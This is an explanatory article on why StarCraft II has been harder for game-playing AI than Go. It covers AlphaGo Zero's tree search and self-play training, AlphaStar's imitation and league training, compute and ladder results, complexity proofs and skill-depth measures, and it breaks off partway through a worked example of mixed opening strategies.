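# Why StarCraft II has been harder for AI than Go, although its strategy is arguably simpler

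## The two games and how programs learn to play them

Researchers in artificial intelligence have used both Go and StarCraft II to test learning programs. Go is a Chinese board game more than 2,500 years old. StarCraft II, released by Blizzard Entertainment in 2010, is a real-time strategy game, in which players gather resources, build and fight at the same time, without taking turns. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. Go programs have since become stronger than any human player. Programs took longer to play StarCraft II well and have mastered it less completely, even though many players and commentators think its strategy is shallower than Go's.

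### Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, which has 361 intersections, or points. Under the official rules of the American Go Association (1991), a player places one stone on an empty point or passes on each turn. Stones never move once placed, but a player who surrounds a connected group of enemy stones, so that no empty point adjoins the group along the lines, captures the whole group and removes it. A player may not make a move that leaves their own stones surrounded in this way, or one that recreates an earlier position of the whole board with the same player to move. The ban on repetition, known as the ko rule, stops the two sides from capturing and recapturing the same stone forever.

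Two passes in a row normally end the game. The players then agree on which stones could not have escaped capture and remove them. Each player's score is the number of empty points they have surrounded minus the number of stones they have lost. White gets extra points for moving second (5½ in the 1991 rules), and the half point prevents a draw.

In Go, both players see every stone, and the rules determine exactly what the board will look like after any move. A player has at most 361 points to choose from, and fewer as the board fills up.

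### A game of StarCraft II

Most competitive games of StarCraft II are one against one. To win, a player has to accumulate resources, construct production buildings, amass an army and eliminate all of the opponent's buildings, according to *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds et al., 2017), the paper with which DeepMind and Blizzard opened the game to AI researchers. In practice, players do most of these things at once.

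The two players begin in different parts of the map, each with a small base and a few workers. The workers collect two resources, minerals and vespene gas, and every building and unit costs one or both. Good players spend their first minerals mostly on more workers, which bring in more minerals. They also need supply structures, which raise the limit on how many units they can own, and buildings that produce soldiers. Some buildings become available only after others, so a player who wants a fleet of aircraft has to put up a chain of structures first. Players call the sequence of these early purchases a build order.

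In 2026 Blizzard cut the number of starting workers from 12 to eight, almost completely reversing a 2015 change, according to PCGamesN. Older descriptions of the first minutes, and every game that DeepMind's program played in 2019, therefore start from a larger economy than today's games.

Each base's resources run out, so players have to expand to new sites on the map. Blizzard's *StarCraft II 5.0.16 PTR Patch Notes*, written for the test version of the 2026 patch, list 11,200 minerals at each base. An expansion takes time to return the minerals spent on it, and the same minerals could buy soldiers now. Whether expanding is safe depends on what the opponent is doing, but the fog of war hides any part of the map where a player has no units, including the enemy base from the beginning. To find out whether an early attack is coming, the player has to send a unit across the map to scout, then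 adjust the build order to what it finds.

In the middle of the game the armies meet, and players have to direct battles while keeping workers mining and factories producing. Blizzard's introduction for new players recommends threatening the enemy's front with the main force and dropping units behind enemy lines to sabotage the economy, which gives both sides two places to look after. Within a battle, players can order single units to retreat, spread out or pick a vulnerable target, and they call this detailed control micro-management. The screen shows only part of the map in detail, next to a small overview of the whole, so players watching a battle can't see exactly what is happening at their base.

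A StarCraft II player loses when all their buildings are gone, though the losing side usually gives up well before that. The game updates 22.4 times a second, or about once every 45 milliseconds, at the faster of the two speeds that Vinyals and Ewalds' team describe. It keeps updating whether or not anyone gives an order. Games typically last from a few minutes to an hour.

Before the game starts, each player picks one of three races with different units and buildings. The Terrans are human colonists with a versatile army of infantry, armoured vehicles and warships. The Zerg are a swarm of alien creatures, many of which take few resources to produce, and their basic fighters hatch in pairs. The Protoss are an alien people with advanced technology, whose individual warriors are stronger than those of the other races. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) point out in *Grandmaster level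 in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that each race calls for its own strategies, both for the player who uses it and for the player who faces it. The three races make six possible pairings, and a complete player has to know all of them.

### Policy, value function and tree search

For most of the history of computer games, strong programs combined a search function, which looked ahead through possible moves and replies, with an evaluation function, which scored each resulting position. In the textbook *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) traces this design from a paper Alan Turing wrote in 1952 to Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The classic search tried every move, because one that looked harmless might lead to an attack many moves later. This worked badly in Go. Progress came in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples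 only some lines of play, but Go programs remained much weaker than the champions for another decade.

AlphaGo closed the gap by adding neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers that a training process fits to examples. Its networks supplied a policy, which gives a probability to each possible action in a situation, and a value function, which estimates how likely the player is to win from there. The policy narrows the search to a few promising moves, and with the value function the program doesn't have to play every line out to the end.

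AlphaGo learned its first policy from games by human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started from a network with random settings and improved it by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a reward. The program trained by playing against copies of itself, a method called self-play, and its reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. AlphaGo Zero also merged the policy and the value function into one network, which takes the board and its recent history as input and outputs move probabilities and a single number for the expected result.

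The search works as follows. Before each move, the program builds a tree of possible continuations, with the current position at the root and a branch for every legal move. The tree grows one simulation at a time. For each branch the program keeps a record that includes P, the probability that the policy gave to the move; N, the number of simulations that have gone through it; and Q, the average value of the positions they reached. A simulation begins at the root and at each position takes the move with the highest score:

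score = Q + c × P × √(simulations through this position) / (1 + N)

The constant c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has hardly tried. Suppose c is 1 and 16 simulations have gone through a position, 15 of them by move A and one by move B. If A has a P of 0.5 and a Q of 0.10, its score is 0.10 + 0.5 × 4/16, or 0.225. If B has a P of 0.2 and a Q of 0.05, its score is 0.05 + 0.2 × 4/2, or 0.45. The next simulation therefore tries B, although A has done better so far. If B keeps giving poor results, its second term shrinks as its N rises, and the search returns to A.

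When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. Its move probabilities become the P of the new branches, and its value updates the averages along the path back up the tree. After 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds, AlphaGo Zero chose its move according to how often the simulations had visited each move.

The search makes the network much stronger. Silver and Schrittwieser's team measured this on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The network of their strongest version scored 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with search.

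### One round of training

AlphaGo Zero's training repeated a cycle with four steps, which ran in parallel on many machines.

1. The best version so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with a full search before every move. For the first 30 moves of a game it picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, and some random noise in the probabilities at the root gives every legal move a chance. This is exploration: trying actions that do not look best yet, in order to find better ones.
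2. The program stores every position from these games with two labels. One is the set of move probabilities that came out of the search, and the other is the eventual winner of the game.
3. A training process draws batches of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network so that its output comes closer to the labels.
4. After every 1,000 batches, the new network plays 400 games against the best version. If it wins more than 55 percent of them, it takes over the job of generating games.

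In the third step, "closer" has an exact meaning. For each position the training process reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the actual result, v the network's prediction of it, π the search's probability for a move and p the network's probability for the same move, with the sum running over all moves. The first term is the error of the value function. The second becomes smaller as the policy's probabilities approach those of the search. (A small further term keeps the network's numbers from growing too large.)

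The cycle works because the search usually finds stronger moves than the policy that guides it would choose. Training teaches the network to pick, without searching, moves that previously took 1,600 simulations to find. The next search starts from better probabilities and values, so it finds even stronger moves.

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and played 4.9 million games in three days. After three hours it captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. After 19 hours it showed a grasp of which groups live and die and of how to build influence. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. An identical network that Silver and colleagues trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better but played worse. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo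 Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), followed within months and is a simpler and more general form of the same method. It drops the fourth step, so a single network changes continually and always plays its own latest version. It also stops treating rotated and mirrored boards as equivalent examples, which is valid in Go but not in chess or shogi (Japanese chess). The program learned all three games with almost the same settings, starting each time from random play. In Go it used 800 simulations a move and trained on 21 million games in 34 hours, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games. It then won 60 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

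### Why the method needs a simulator

Both programs are given the rules of the game and do not have to learn them. Their search constantly uses a simulator, which is software that applies these rules. Each time a simulation follows a move, the simulator works out the resulting position, lists the legal replies, and recognises and scores a finished game.

The simulator has to be fast. If a game of Go lasts about 200 moves, then 4.9 million games with 1,600 simulations a move require roughly 1.6 trillion simulations, each of which follows a path of moves through the tree. Go suits this well because simulating a move only requires adding a stone and checking for captures. The simulator also has to be exact. A search that looks 20 moves ahead relies on 20 successive positions being right, and a mistake in an early one makes the later ones unreliable. Finally, the search has to return to the same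 starting position 1,600 times before choosing a move, which is possible only if the program has complete information about that position.

Silver and Schrittwieser's team wrote that their method applies most directly to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both players see the whole state. A program can search ahead without being given the rules, however. MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2019, learned its own model of how a game responds to actions and searched inside that model, and it played Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games well. But it still needed a model good enough to search in.

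### AlphaStar

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program of 2019, has a policy and a value function and learns by reinforcement learning, but it uses no tree search. The researchers left out search because search-based methods run into trouble when the model of the game is imperfect. Vinyals and colleagues first trained the network to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 percent of the rankings. It learned to predict a player's next action from everything the player had seen and done so far. Then it played against other programs, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and a penalty for drifting too far from the human way of playing. Its opponents came from a pool called the league, which contained frozen earlier versions of the program and specialists trained to find weaknesses in the others. Twelve programs trained side by side for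 44 days, and the league grew to almost 900 players. During a game, the policy alone chooses each action, because the value function is needed only for training. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the highest league of human players on Blizzard's online ladder.

### The two games side by side

The table compares the two games from the point of view of a human or program playing them. The number of actions for StarCraft II is an estimate based on how AlphaStar gives orders, and it would be different with another interface.

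| | Go | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|
| Visible state | The whole board, for both players | A player's own units and what they can see; the fog of war hides the rest |
| Turns or clock | Players alternate, one move at a time | No turns; the game updates 22.4 times a second and both players act at will |
| Actions at one moment | At most 361 points, or a pass | About 10²⁶ |
| Length of a game | About 200 moves between strong players | A few minutes to an hour; about ten minutes and thousands of actions in AlphaStar's games |

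## How much harder StarCraft II has been

"Harder for AI" can mean that programs play a game less well against people, need more computing and practice to play it well, or need more outside help, such as records of human games or hand-coded parts. A game can be harder in one of these ways but not another. For example, a program could beat everyone after an enormous training run, or learn on one computer but only by copying people.

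### Playing strength in Go

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 on even terms, with neither side given a head start. A later version beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0 on the same terms in 2017, and AlphaGo Zero was stronger still. Efimenko (2026) writes in *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, a course for Go players, that people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms.

So when Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo in July 2026, the organisers gave him a handicap. KataGo is an open-source program that David Wu released in 2019, and it learns from self-play with tree search, much as AlphaZero did. Shin lost the first game badly, but won the second by 4½ points and the third by 11½ to take the match 2–1.

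The main part of the handicap was two stones. Shin, as Black, had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move instead of the usual one, as if White had passed on the first turn. By custom, White also gives up nearly all of the points that normally make up for moving second. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 put the advantage at about 17 points in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). According to the news site 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin began the last game 18½ points ahead, with a 99 percent chance of winning.

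An estimate like that assumes two equal players. KataGo learns to predict results from games against itself, so 99 percent means roughly that a copy of KataGo, starting with Shin's two stones, would lose one game in a hundred. Shin lost one of his three games, which is a small sample, but the final scores also suggest a gap in skill. KataGo won back 12 to 14 points of its deficit in the second game and 5 to 7 in the third. These figures overstate the gap a little, because a player with a big lead gives up some points for safety. Shin avoided fights and protected his lead, and he said afterwards that he had thought he was losing in the middle of the second game.

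The other part of the handicap was time. Shin had five hours for each game, followed by 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and, according to 羊城晚报, had to stop computing while Shin was thinking. The second game lasted 299 moves and almost five hours, but KataGo can have used at most about 50 minutes of that. Programs of this kind play better when they search longer, so these limits weakened it.

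PC Gamer's September 2026 headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, doesn't mention that Shin had a head start, so someone who read only the headline would think that people had caught up. Shin's win was still an achievement. Before the match, people in the Go world thought that even one win would be a success, and KataGo had decisively beaten other professionals who took two stones. But the match also showed how large the gap was, because the best human player was only about even with KataGo when he had two extra stones and the program had a short clock.

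### Playing strength in StarCraft II

Researchers had held competitions between StarCraft programs for about a decade before 2019, but according to Vinyals and colleagues, no program had beaten a professional or even a strong casual player. The best programs also relied on abilities that people don't have, such as seeing the whole map at once or giving tens of thousands of commands a minute.

AlphaStar's main test against people took place in 2019 on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, under limits on its speed and its view of the map. The program played from anonymous accounts. Its opponents had agreed that they might meet it but did not know when they did, and the service chose the opponents and maps as it does for anyone else. DeepMind tested three stages of training. The version that had only imitated human games averaged a matchmaking rating (MMR, the number that ranks StarCraft II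 players online) of 3,699, which put it above 84 percent of players. After 27 days of league training, AlphaStar was in the top half percent. After 44 days it played 30 games with each race, with these results:

| Race played by AlphaStar | MMR | Games won | Ranked players below it | Expected wins against a player rated 6,334 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | 99.93% | 46% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | 99.86% | 31% |
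| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | 99.76% | 19% |

The last column follows from Blizzard's model of the ratings, which is approximately

chance of winning = Φ((own rating − opponent's rating) / 568)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a rating gap into a probability of winning. Two players with the same rating each win half their games, and a player who is 568 points ahead wins about 84 percent of games. The rating of 6,334 belonged to Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player who worked with DeepMind on the project.

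AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of players on the European server, but about 90,000 people had a rank there. The percentages in the table therefore leave about 60 people above its Protoss play, 130 above its Terran and 220 above its Zerg. The best players in the world were rated around 7,000, and by Blizzard's model the Protoss version would win about one game in ten against them and the Zerg version about one in fifty. AlphaStar played like a professional with its best race, but it was clearly weaker than the champions.

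The ratings are also rough. They are based on 30 games for each race and have standard errors of about 130 to 160 points, so the difference between Protoss and Terran could easily be chance. AlphaStar played on only four maps, because Blizzard had replaced some of the others a few weeks earlier and DeepMind did not retrain the program for the new ones. This probably made little difference, since human players can also rule out some of the seven maps in use.

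A bigger limitation is that people rarely had the chance to study AlphaStar. On the ladder, a player faced an unknown opponent and then moved on. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure how easily people could exploit the program by playing it repeatedly. Repeated play mattered in the Go match, where Shin lost the first game, changed his approach, and won the next two. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) quotes Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional who had lost 5–0 to an earlier, less restricted version, as saying of the final one, "I can still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

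Other results favor the programs. At Blizzard's BlizzCon in November 2019, Joona "Serral" Sotala of Finland, the 2018 world champion, lost most of a handful of informal games to AlphaStar, though he was not playing on his own equipment. In 2020 SCC, a program from the Chinese company inspir.ai, beat Grandmaster players in test matches and top professionals at a live event. In 2023 a team that included Tencent researchers presented ROA-Star, a program designed to infer the opponent's strategy during the game. The team described it as superhuman.

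Programs have beaten professional StarCraft II players several times, but a few games at an event give people little more chance to find a weakness than the ladder did. The evidence in Go is much stronger, because the best player in the world lost one of three long games despite a large head start.

### Computing and practice

AlphaStar took a lot of computing power to train. Each of its twelve agents used 32 of Google's specialised chips for the full 44 days, for a total of 384 chips and about 17,000 chip-days. Each agent also had 16,000 games of StarCraft II running at once, which took about 4,200 ordinary processor cores per agent, or about 50,000 in total.

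Each agent practiced far more than any person could. Vinyals and colleagues report that training processed about 50,000 decisions a second for each agent, and that the agents looked at the game every 0.37 seconds on average. Over 44 days, this adds up to about 2,200 years of play per agent, or about 1,100 years if the 50,000 decisions include repeats, because the system went through all its data twice. A person who played ten hours a day for ten years would have about four years of practice.

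Go also took a lot of computation. AlphaZero trained for 34 hours on 5,000 of Google's chips, or about 7,000 chip-days. AlphaStar used more than twice as many chip-days on newer chips that were several times faster, so StarCraft II may have taken about ten times as much computation. But Go took more if we count how often the networks ran. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero searched before every move of its 29 million training games, which required roughly nine trillion runs of its network. All twelve AlphaStar agents together made between one and two trillion decisions, each needing only one run because AlphaStar doesn't search. Neither comparison is exact, because the networks differ in size and design. But the amounts of computation DeepMind used for the two games were not wildly different, and StarCraft II took more only when compared with AlphaZero, which used less than AlphaGo Zero.

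The computation needed to train a strong Go program then fell quickly. KataGo's first long training run, in 2019, took 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. It became stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of AlphaZero, which had needed thousands of processors for two weeks. Wu estimated that KataGo used about one-fiftieth of the computation, thanks to changes to the training method and the network, some of them specific to Go.

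The computing needed for strong StarCraft II programs also fell, but with more difficulty. SCC used about a tenth of AlphaStar's computing. Tencent's TStarBot-X, from 2020, used far less than AlphaStar and could compete with expert human players, but its developers found that repeating AlphaStar's method at that smaller scale did not work. They had to add new kinds of training opponents and some hand-written rules to guide the program's choices. The Chinese open-source project DI-star published a Grandmaster-level program and its code, though only for games between two Zerg players.

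Hobbyists can now train programs for similar games at home. In October 2026 a Reddit user called ToraxXx presented an agent for Warcraft III, an older real-time strategy game from Blizzard, trained on a single desktop computer. According to *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* (Voss, 2026), it won 90 percent of its games against the built-in "insane" computer opponent, which sees the whole map and collects resources at twice the normal rate. The agent received numbers such as the position and health of each unit, which take much less computation to process than pictures of the screen. During training, the system kept changing the computer opponent's income so that the agent won about half the time, because it would learn little if it always won or always lost.

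This is impressive for one person, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would do against people. The agent's training included the built-in opponent, so it may have learned that opponent's habits in particular. Beating such an opponent is also a low standard. After only imitating human play, AlphaStar's Protoss network won 96 percent of its games against one of StarCraft II's strong built-in opponents, but it was rated about 2,700 points below the final Protoss version. Unlike the Warcraft opponent, that one gets no extra resources. AlphaStar's ladder results don't support Voss's claim that it is superhuman.

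### Outside help

The difference in outside help is easier to see. AlphaGo Zero needed only the rules of Go and the knowledge that a rotated or mirrored board is equivalent to the original. It played better than a network with the same architecture trained on human games.

AlphaStar used human games at every stage. After the first round of imitation, DeepMind trained it further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. Human games also guided the reinforcement learning that followed. The researchers summarized the player's strategy in each recorded game, listing the first 20 buildings and units and everything else the player made. In some training games, the main agents received one of these summaries and an extra reward for following it. In one of DeepMind's experiments, an agent trained without any human data ended up weaker than the game's built-in opponent. DeepMind wrote that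 a program without prior knowledge would have "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies.

The program also relied on its programmers' knowledge, though much less than earlier StarCraft programs, most of which consisted largely of hand-written rules. Vinyals and colleagues say they needed to know StarCraft to choose what to include in the strategy summary. They also had to define how similar two build orders are, so that the program could earn a partial reward for coming close. But no one wrote rules for how to fight a battle or when to expand, and one network for each race made all the decisions.

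Most of AlphaStar's improvement came from playing other programs. Imitating human games took it to an average rating of 3,699, and reinforcement learning raised that to about 6,050. By Blizzard's rating model, the final version would almost never lose to the one that had only imitated people. Human games gave AlphaStar a starting point and kept it practising a variety of strategies.

### Whether StarCraft II got less attention

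Some of this difference may come from how much work people have put into the two games. DeepMind published no stronger successor to AlphaStar after 2019, and OpenAI, which had beaten the world champions at the team strategy game Dota 2 that year, moved on to language models. Go needs much less computing, and volunteers have kept improving open-source programs such as KataGo. With the same attention, StarCraft II programs might be as far ahead of people as Go programs are.

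AlphaStar was still improving when its training ended, rising from the top 0.5 percent of players on day 27 to the top 0.15 percent on day 44. Smaller teams then matched or passed it with less computing power, which suggests that it was well short of the limit of what was possible. *Mastering Real-Time Strategy Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an article by a developer who trained a program for a smaller game on one graphics processor, says few people followed up the 2019 projects because they were so expensive.

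Continued work has produced stronger agents in Generals.io, a much simpler game than StarCraft II. Two players start with one square each on a grid, grow their armies and try to capture the other's general, and neither can see the whole map. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) trained an agent for 36 hours on a single graphics processor, and it reached the top of the human rankings. Like AlphaStar, it started from human games. For their next agent, described in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, they dropped human games, the extra rewards that had guided the first agent, and the pool of varied opponents. The new agent still reached first place among more than 5,000 players. It also won 199 of 269 games against the two best humans, according to the project's page, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*.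 AlphaStar's test included no such long series against top players.

The agent took 260 billion steps of practice, more than any single AlphaStar agent by the estimates above, even though the game is much simpler. The training was practical because the researchers made their simulator 10,000 times faster. Nobody outside Blizzard can rewrite StarCraft II in the same way, because it is a large commercial program that only the company can change. Some of the computation StarCraft II requires for AI therefore goes to running the game itself, which has nothing to do with how hard it is to play well.

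A program mastered Generals.io without training on human games, even though the game has hidden information and a running clock, so neither feature makes that impossible. But Generals.io has a far smaller range of units, buildings and commands than StarCraft II, so the program's success doesn't show that the same method would work in StarCraft II.

The lack of attention since 2019 can explain why programs have not moved far ahead of StarCraft II professionals the way they have in Go. It explains much less about DeepMind's results in 2019. By then the company had worked on StarCraft II for more than two years and used computing on a scale comparable to that of its Go programs. Yet its program needed human games, which AlphaGo Zero had done without in 2017, and was weaker than the best players.

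## What it means to call StarCraft II strategically simpler

When players call StarCraft II strategically simpler than Go, by "strategy" they usually mean a plan for winning. Strategic skill in this sense is skill at choosing among plans, apart from carrying them out. For example, attacking early with a few soldiers is a plan, while producing the soldiers on time and controlling them in the fight are part of carrying it out. Tavares (2017) makes a similar distinction in *Algorithm Selection in Zero-Sum Computer Games*, noting that people who play complex computer games rely on strategies to guide their low-level actions because they have no time to weigh every action.

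Go players choose among plans too, such as surrounding a corner or giving up a few stones to become stronger elsewhere. Carrying out a plan in Go takes thought but no dexterity. A player attacking a group, for example, has to work out move by move whether the group can escape. Go players call this reading, and many count it as tactics, so under a narrow definition of strategy, part of what makes Go deep isn't strategy either.

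One game can be called strategically simpler than another if its players need less knowledge and calculation to choose good plans, assuming players of both games carry out their plans equally well. A strategically simpler game can still be very hard to play.

### Rules, positions and difficulty

A game with few rules isn't necessarily strategically simple. Wolfe's *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard* describes Go as a game with relatively simple rules that is strategically very challenging. StarCraft II has dozens of units and buildings, and CNRS News' *AI's Next Move* (2017) compares its three races to a game of chess in which White and Black have entirely different pieces. A new player has to memorize much more to play StarCraft II sensibly, but that doesn't necessarily make the choices harder, and even a few rules can have consequences that are hard to foresee. Kharma and Schintke's *Solving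 Go under Positional Superko* (2026) computed the results of perfect play on small boards. On a 4 by 7 board, Black can win all 28 points if the rules only stop a player from immediately retaking a stone, but wins by just 12 if they forbid recreating any earlier position.

The number of possible positions is also a poor guide to strategic complexity. Each point on a Go board is empty, black or white, so the board has at most 3³⁶¹, or about 10¹⁷², arrangements. Plaat cites a conservative estimate of 10¹⁶⁸⁵ states for StarCraft. Most of these differ in ways that don't affect the players' plans, such as a worker standing slightly further to the left.

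Estimates of the number of possible games have the same problem. *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games* (2018), a paper on predicting what the fog of war hides, assumes 50 units with 25 meaningfully different orders each, and 21,600 moments at which to give them. This comes to about 10 to the power of 1.5 million possible games, although the paper adds that many of StarCraft's states are improbable or hard to reach. Even a shallow game can be played in a huge number of ways. If two players each write down a 2,000-digit number and the higher number wins, there are about 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible games, but the best strategy is to write only nines.

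A simple strategy also doesn't make a game easy for people. Sprinters have few plans to choose from, yet very few can win a championship. StarCraft II requires speed, accuracy and attention to several places at once, so learning to play it well can take years even if choosing a plan is easy.

### Computational complexity

Complexity theory studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets larger. A real Go board has a fixed size, so researchers study Go on an n by n board, and StarCraft on maps of any size with any number of units. They ask how hard it is to tell whether a player can force a win from a given position.

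Their results use three classes of problems. NP contains problems whose solutions a computer can check in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. PSPACE contains problems a computer can solve using memory limited in the same way. EXPTIME contains problems it can solve in time that grows at most exponentially, like 2ⁿ. Everything in NP is also in PSPACE, and everything in PSPACE is also in EXPTIME. A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as difficult as everything in that class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class.

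Lichtenstein and Sipser proved in *GO is Polynomial-Space Hard* that Go is PSPACE-hard. They took logical formulas of the form "there is a choice for me such that, for every choice of yours, there is a choice for me", and so on, and turned them into a game on a network of points, then turned that game into Go positions. Working out who wins such a position therefore also determines whether the formula is true. According to the survey *Playing Games with Algorithms*, many games of limited length are PSPACE-complete because such formulas resemble two players taking turns.

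Wolfe recounts that J. M. Robson later proved that Go is EXPTIME-complete under Japanese rules. This is a stronger result, because solving an EXPTIME-complete problem takes exponential time in the worst case. Robson's proof doesn't apply to rules that forbid recreating any earlier position, such as the Chinese rules.

Viglietta (2012) proved in *Gaming is a hard job, but someone has to do it!* that deciding whether a player can win the original StarCraft (1998) is NP-hard. The proof builds a map of locations joined by canyons, each guarded by an enemy tank. A worker who enters a canyon alone dies, but if two go together, the tank shoots one and the other gets through while it reloads. Most locations hold one trapped worker, whom the player can free by gathering the minerals in the way and then send with the survivor through the next canyon. The player needs the minerals from every location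 to train enough soldiers to win, and so has to find a route that visits each location once and returns to the start. Deciding whether such a route exists is a well-known NP-complete problem.

*On the Complexity of Two-Player Attrition Games Played on Graphs* (Furtak and Buro, 2010) studies simplified battles in which units stand still and each has some health and some attack power. In every round, both sides choose targets at the same time. Deciding whether one side has a sure way to win is PSPACE-hard and in EXPTIME. Even a fight of two units against two can require random choices. In one example, a player whose choice of targets is predictable scores 0 on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, but picking at random between two sensible choices raises the expected score to 0.5.

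Researchers have proved more about how hard Go is than about how hard StarCraft is, but this doesn't show that StarCraft is simpler. The proof that StarCraft is NP-hard only sets a minimum for its difficulty, and Viglietta expects most real-time strategy games to be EXPTIME-hard because they have two players and can last arbitrarily long.

The proofs also don't address strategic decisions such as when to expand or which army to build. In Viglietta's map, the enemy can't gather resources or train units, and the difficulty lies in finding a route. In Furtak and Buro's battles, the difficulty lies in picking targets, which is part of carrying out a plan.

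Perfect play is also out of reach on the full Go board. Kharma and Schintke's program solved the 5 by 5 board in 16 minutes on six processor threads. The largest boards they solved have 30 points, while the full board has 361. But AlphaGo Zero and its successors became stronger than any person without solving Go, so complexity in this sense doesn't determine how hard a game is to learn.

### Counting levels of skill

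Another measure of a game's depth is the number of distinguishable skill levels between a beginner and the champion. In 1980, the backgammon champion Bill Robertie proposed levels spaced so that a player on one level beats a player on the level below 70 to 75 percent of the time. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues, 2015) defines depth as the length of the longest chain of players in which each wins at least 60 percent of games against the next. It gives Go a depth of at least 40, chess 16, the team video game League of Legends 10, backgammon 4 and poker 1.

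Their list doesn't include StarCraft II, but Blizzard's rating model allows a rough estimate. In that model, a player with a 60 percent chance of winning is about 144 rating points ahead, which is one step. The best players have ratings of around 7,000, about 23 steps above the 3,699 reached by the version of AlphaStar that had only imitated people. Every 1,000 points below 3,699 adds about seven more steps, so if the weakest players are another 2,000 points down, the total is about 37, which is close to the figure for Go.

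A community analysis, *SC2 MMR Stats*, compared StarCraft II with fast online chess instead. It converted the ratings to one scale and found that they cover essentially the same range in both games.

These numbers are much less reliable than they look, partly because Cauwet and colleagues don't use the same step size throughout. They give Go on the 9 by 9 board a depth of 14, based on a range of about 2,200 Elo points. If each step meant winning 60 percent of games against the level below, or about 70 Elo points, that range would make 31 levels. A depth of 14 fits steps of a little over 70 percent. For the full board, they cite one estimate of 13 classes of players, each winning 75 percent of games against the class below, and convert it to 35 steps of 60 percent. The large gap between Go and chess may therefore come partly from a difference in units.

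The count also depends on who plays. Jerdee and Newman (2023) point out in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies* that the gap between the best and worst players tends to grow as more people take part, so they instead count the levels between a typical pair of players. A player one level above another wins 73 percent of the time. On this measure, online chess scores 1.17 and tournaments of Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fighting game, score 1.77, but few people would conclude that the fighting game has the deeper strategy. Jerdee and Newman avoid the phrase "depth of game" because their number partly reflects the range of people competing.

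Go players disagree about whether to count the lowest ranks. Ranks run from about 30 kyu for beginners to 1 kyu, followed by the dan ranks for strong players. In the forum thread *Playing other abstract board games?*, one participant argued that the steps from 30 to 20 kyu are weak evidence of Go's depth, because players at that stage are mostly learning to avoid blunders. Leaving those steps out would reduce Go's lead over chess.

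Short games also get lower scores on this measure, and a game of StarCraft II often lasts ten minutes, while a serious game of Go can take hours. Someone who wins 60 percent of single games wins about 65 percent of best-of-three matches, so counting matches instead of games would give StarCraft II more skill levels without changing its strategy.

The most important objection is that the count includes every advantage that helps a player win. Cauwet and colleagues give the example of a game that the older player always wins, which would have enormous depth by this measure. In StarCraft II, a player one level higher may have the same plans but produce soldiers faster or control them better. Go requires hardly any physical skill, so nearly all of its levels reflect differences in judgment and reading ahead. Even if both games have about 40 levels, many more of Go's could be levels of strategy.

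*Modern Techniques for Ancient Games* (2021) comes closer to what players mean by describing strategic depth as the number and complexity of the strategies that players can learn. It also refers to a "strategy ladder" proposed by Lantz and colleagues. But it is hard to decide what counts as one strategy. For example, two versions of an early attack that differ by ten seconds could count as one strategy or two.

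### A choice between three openings

As an example of a simple strategic problem, suppose StarCraft II had only three openings and both players carried them out equally well. A rush attacks early with a few soldiers, a greedy opening takes a second base at once and leaves it almost undefended, and a safe opening builds defenders first. The table gives invented numbers for the chance that the player using the opening listed on the left wins.

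| | Against rush | Against greedy | Against safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| Greedy | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Safe | 65% | 40% | 50% |

Each opening loses to one of the others, so a player who always uses the same one is easy to beat. It's better to choose at random, in proportions that leave the opponent no good reply. Let r, g and s be the probabilities of a rush, a greedy opening and a safe one. The edge of an opening is its winning chance minus 50 percent. Against this mixture, the edges in percentage points are:

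- Rush: 20g − 15s
- Greedy: 10s − 20r
- Safe: 15r − 10g

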